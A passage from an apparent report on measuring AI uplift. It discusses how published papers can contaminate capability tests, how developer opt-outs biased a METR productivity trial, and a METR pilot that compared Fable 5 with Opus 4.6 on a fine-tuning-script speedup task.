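The test will be difficult to repeat unchanged on later models because one of the two papers is now public, and a new agent could look up its findings. Kirgis and colleagues can use new unpublished papers instead, but then the test's difficulty changes along with the model.

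When people work alongside the models, who takes part can also distort a comparison. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* how this undermined a METR trial that compared work with and without AI. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial probably lost many of the people who benefited most, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

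METR's newer design avoids this by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

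Random assignment prevented stronger researchers from choosing the newer model and anyone from saving it for easier work. The result is in hours, so it doesn't depend on a capability scale. But the pilot covers only one task and two models, and METR published it as an unpolished note. It measures how much a model helps a person, which may differ from how well the model works alone. The same design could test unattended runs by removing the participants, and adding a third generation of models could begin to show whether the gains are growing.
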